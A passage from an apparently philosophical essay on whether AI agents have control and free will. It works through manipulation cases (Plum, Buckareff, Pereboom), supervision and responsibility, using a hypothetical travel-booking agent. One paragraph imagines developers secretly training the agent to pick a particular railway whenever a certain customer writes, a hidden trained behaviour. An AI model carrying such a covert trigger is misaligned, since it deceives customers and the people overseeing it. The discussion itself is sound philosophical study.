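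Buckareff rejects the comparison between the button and ordinary determinism. He uses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The man moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist determines whether he moves, so the man isn't in control. Buckareff argues that Plum is in the same situation when the neuroscientists press their button. Plum starts by intending to make up his mind, but they guide the process to the result they want. Buckareff concludes that Plum doesn't intentionally *decide* to kill Ms White.

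If Buckareff is right, making a difference isn't enough for control. Plum's intention makes a difference to the murder, since he wouldn't have committed it without that intention. But on Buckareff's view, to have control, Plum must also guide the process that leads to the intention.

Determinism doesn't matter here, because the neuroscientists would still be guiding Plum if their button only made the murder more likely. Bad news can make someone more selfish, but she responds to the news herself, and nobody is using it to guarantee a particular decision. Like Roskies, Buckareff accepts that a device in the brain can support someone's agency.

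Buckareff's explanation depends on the intentions of a second agent, which creates a difficulty. Pereboom says it would make no difference if Plum's manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance. Buckareff can deal with a device that a surgeon has programmed, because it carries out the surgeon's intentions, but a chance machine carries out nobody's intentions. He therefore seems to have no reason to say that it takes away Plum's agency, even if it changes Plum's brain exactly as the neuroscientists would. The neuroscientists' involvement clearly matters for blame, since it gives us someone else to blame, but it is harder to see why it should affect how much control Plum has. If a faulty chip strengthened the travel agent's goal by the same amount as the employee did, the agent would have no more control over its booking than it had in the employee's case.

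Training most resembles the cases in which other people program Plum or bring him up, and Buckareff leaves those cases open. He mentions philosophers who argue that a programmed agent merely executes its designer's plan. Their argument fits some kinds of training well. Suppose developers secretly trained the travel agent to choose a particular railway company whenever a certain customer wrote. The developers would have decided that booking in advance, and the agent would just be carrying out their decision.

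It fits a general concern for emissions less well, because the developers don't know what future customers will write, and the flexible agent can still set the concern aside. Developers do have far more precise tools than parents and can keep adjusting a model until it behaves as they want. The more exactly they fix what the agent will do in particular situations, the less is left for it to control.

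Michael McKenna instead accepts that even a manipulated Plum can be free and responsible, as long as he meets the compatibilist conditions. On that view, training doesn't threaten control. But we can distinguish supplying a goal from taking over a decision without going that far. Most people's goals have a history they didn't choose, but it is very rare for someone else to adjust a person's neurons while they deliberate.

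### Working with and for people

Sven Nyholm thinks that machines act only in collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that an agent can be dormant between tasks, but this addresses only who initiates the activity. He adds that initiative is a matter of degree. For example, a drone with the long-term task of watching a coastline might have to respond to threats that nobody had described to it.

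Whether people supervise and manage the system is a separate issue, and it depends on how a company uses it. If an employee checks every booking and rejects those she dislikes, her judgement also makes a difference to which tickets customers receive, and Nyholm's description is accurate. If the travel agent makes 500 bookings overnight and nobody looks at them, people may have a duty to supervise it, but they aren't doing so. Being part of a collaboration also doesn't rule out control. A human assistant who books trips for her manager follows instructions and works towards someone else's goal, but we would normally say that she chose the train.

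*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* raises a more practical worry, that developers will use List's account to avoid blame. If a sufficiently complex system counts as free, a company can say that the system decided and the company didn't. To prevent this, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three levels:

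- **Functional autonomy:** the system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without people directing it at each step.
- **Strong free will:** it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. This supposedly requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.
- **Moral responsibility:** it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

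On this scheme, present AI systems reach at most functional autonomy, and people remain responsible for what they do.

The company's excuse doesn't follow from List's account either, because he doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. And even if the travel agent were responsible, the company could be responsible too. List compares AI systems to corporations, which he thinks can also meet his three conditions. He cites Kendy Hess's argument that corporations act for reasons of their own and aren't just puppets of the people who found them and set their goals. Holding a corporation responsible for an oil spill doesn't excuse the director who cancelled the safety inspections.

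The critique also claims that List treats goals and beliefs as convenient summaries with no causal effect. This misreads List, because his third condition requires goals and beliefs to be the difference-making causes of what the agent does.

Its point about revising goals is stronger. The flexible travel agent can set emissions aside when a customer is travelling for an operation, but it does so because training also gave it some concern for her health. People revise their goals in a similar way, by appealing to other things they already value. The critique follows Robert Kane, who holds that free will requires an agent to be the ultimate source of its own ends. That requirement is too strict, for the reason List gave earlier. A more realistic requirement is that an agent can revise a goal in light of its values. Most adults have done this, for example by deciding that a career no longer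 matters so much to them.

A decision like that can affect what a person wants for years. Tononi and colleagues emphasise that free decisions can change who we become, and they think this increases our responsibility. The travel agent's weights, however, don't change while it is in use. It might conclude in one conversation that punctuality matters more than emissions, but the next customer will get an agent with the original goal unless the software saves a note about it or the developers retrain the model. So the agent may have a good deal of control over which ticket it books but almost none over its future goals.
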